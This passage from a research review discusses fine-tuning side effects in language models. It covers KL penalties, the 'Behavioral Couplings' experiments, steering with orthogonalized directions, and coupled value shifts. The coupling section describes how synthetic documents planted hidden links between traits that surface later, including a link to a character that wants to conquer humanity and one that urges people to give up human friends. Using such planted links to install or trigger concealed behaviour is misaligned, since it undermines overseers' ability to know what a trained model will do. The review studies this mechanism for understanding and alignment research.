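Elcock and colleagues tried several values of β on two of their models:

| β | Average change in behaviour, in points | Measures clearly shifted, out of 112 |
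|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 |

The penalty also moved the concept distances back towards their original values. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen trained on mathematics, for instance, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 at a β of 0.05 and 0.92 at higher β. The penalty applies to good and bad changes alike, so it also undid some improvements.

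The KL penalty in the reinforcement learning runs is unlikely to explain on its own why they changed so little. Its β was only 0.005, and in supervised fine-tuning, a β ten times as large barely reduced the changes. The comparison is rough because the two coefficients belong to different losses.

The supervised runs also had learning rates two to four times as high and more than twice as many updates, which could explain much of the difference. The difference may also arise because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, to which it already assigns fairly high probability, while training on a reference solution may require much larger changes to its predictions. An experimenter could test this by fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, with the same learning rate and number of updates. Each method also had only one run per model and task, so the comparison needs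 repeating before we attribute the difference to reinforcement learning itself.

### Links learned from documents

Training a model on one behaviour sometimes changes another. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created links between behaviours on purpose in *Behavioral Couplings*, so their paper is the clearest demonstration that a model can learn a link from text and act on it only later.

They wrote three sets of 1,000 documents, each set about an invented character with two traits. One character loves owls and acacia trees. Another studies quantum physics and wants to conquer humanity. The third, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. The researchers mixed these documents with ordinary web pages and trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B to predict the text, as in pretraining. Then they fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that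 showed only the first trait, for example by naming the owl as a favourite animal.

Models trained on only the documents or only the question-and-answer data never showed the second habit. Models trained on both showed it in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and character. For example, a model trained to like owls also named the acacia as its favourite tree.

The effect was fairly specific. When the researchers trained Qwen on a similar habit instead, such as liking cats or explaining science like a teacher, the second habit appeared in at most 10% of answers. For the owl character, though, Qwen may have learned this specificity directly from the documents, because the instructions for writing them included the rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. The instructions for the other two characters had no such rule, so their results are better evidence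 of specificity.

Links could also form a chain. Hahm and colleagues added documents that connect a love of acacias with the Korean city of Gumi and never mention owls. Training the model to like owls then made it name Gumi as its favourite city every time. For the other two characters, the third habit in the chain appeared in 71% and 64% of answers.

The link could already affect behaviour before the question-and-answer fine-tuning. After training on the documents, Qwen named the acacia in 56% of answers when the prompt told it that it loved owls and didn't mention trees. The earlier score of 0% therefore meant only that the test questions didn't evoke the character. In this experiment, the documents created the link, and fine-tuning seems to have changed when the model uses it. However, both models had already been through instruction tuning, so a true base model might behave differently.

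### Removing one behaviour's direction from another's

The simplest internal explanation for these couplings is that the two habits have similar directions, so that pushing a model towards owls also pushes it towards acacias. Hahm and colleagues tested this by steering Qwen after the document training. They first added the direction for one habit and counted how often the other appeared. Then they removed the overlap between the two directions and tried again. If v is the direction for owls and w is the direction for acacias, the new direction is

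v′ = v − (v · w / ‖w‖²) w

With v = (3, 1) and w = (0, 2), for example, v′ is (3, 0), which is at right angles to w. The table shows how often the second habit appeared at the best layer and strength:

| Habit added → habit measured | Original direction | Overlap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Owls → acacias | 60% | 70% |
| Quantum physics → conquering humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Rubber duck → ending friendships | 70% | 60% |

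Removing the overlap made little difference, so similar directions at the steered layer can't fully explain the coupling. Each figure is the best of many combinations and comes from only ten answers, so the small differences between the columns aren't meaningful. But choosing the best combination doesn't explain the whole effect, because the same steering never produced the second habit in a model that hadn't read the documents.

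Two concepts can be linked inside the model even if their directions are at right angles in the layer where the experimenter intervenes. Later layers may have learned to compute "acacia" whenever they receive "owl". An experimenter can test this by adding the owl direction at one layer and removing the acacia direction at every later layer. If acacias disappear from the answers but owls remain, the link depends on the acacia direction in those later layers.

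Another result counts against a simple angle as the explanation. The cosine between two directions is the same whichever comes first, but the coupling sometimes worked only one way. Training on acacias brought out owls in every answer, while training Ducky's model to discourage friendships never brought out the rubber duck. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the training answers, which had no rubber-duck style, may have suppressed it.

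They traced the coupling to the documents and showed that shifting the hidden states triggers it, but they leave the mechanism to future work. No one has yet identified a particular internal correlation that explains it.

### Values that move together

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, looked for coupled change among ten broad human values, such as security, tradition and hedonism, which come from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They gave models short scenes with an action that supports or violates a value, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. After an intervention meant to strengthen or weaken one value, they calculated how much the score for every value had shifted in each scene. They then correlated these shifts across scenes. In this example with invented numbers, the aim is to strengthen security:

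| Shift in | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 | Average | Correlation with security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Tradition | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hedonism | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | −1 |

The averages suggest that tradition and hedonism stayed the same, but tradition moved with security in every scene and hedonism moved against it. To summarise all the pairs, Chen and Shen define

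coupling = √(sum of all squared correlations) / √(number of values)

Steering four models with example prompts produced reported couplings of 0.09 to 0.15. These numbers are hard to interpret because the formula as written includes each value's correlation of 1 with itself, so it can't give less than 1. If the calculation left out these self-correlations, the typical correlation between two different values' shifts was only about 0.03 to 0.05. Shuffling the scenes separately for each value would show how much coupling arises by chance.

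Two values can be reliably correlated even if the model does not link them. If an intervention made a model give more extreme ratings in some scenes than in others, several values could shift together for that reason alone.

Chen and Shen also compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO, a preference-training method, for weakening support for power in a tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They write that supervised fine-tuning achieved the larger gains, but their table shows the reverse. Supervised fine-tuning's gains ranged from −0.081 to 0.029 over six checkpoints, and DPO's from −0.005 to 0.125. The couplings were 0.099 to 0.128 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.122 to 0.158 for DPO. Supervised fine-tuning may have produced slightly less coupling only because it hardly changed the model's support for power.

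All of this evidence comes from the models' ratings, so it can't show whether the values are linked inside the models. But the Qwen model's weights are public, so an experimenter could extract a direction for each value before training and check whether values with similar directions later move together. If they do, removing the direction for tradition while steering towards security would test whether the overlap between the directions makes the two values move together.
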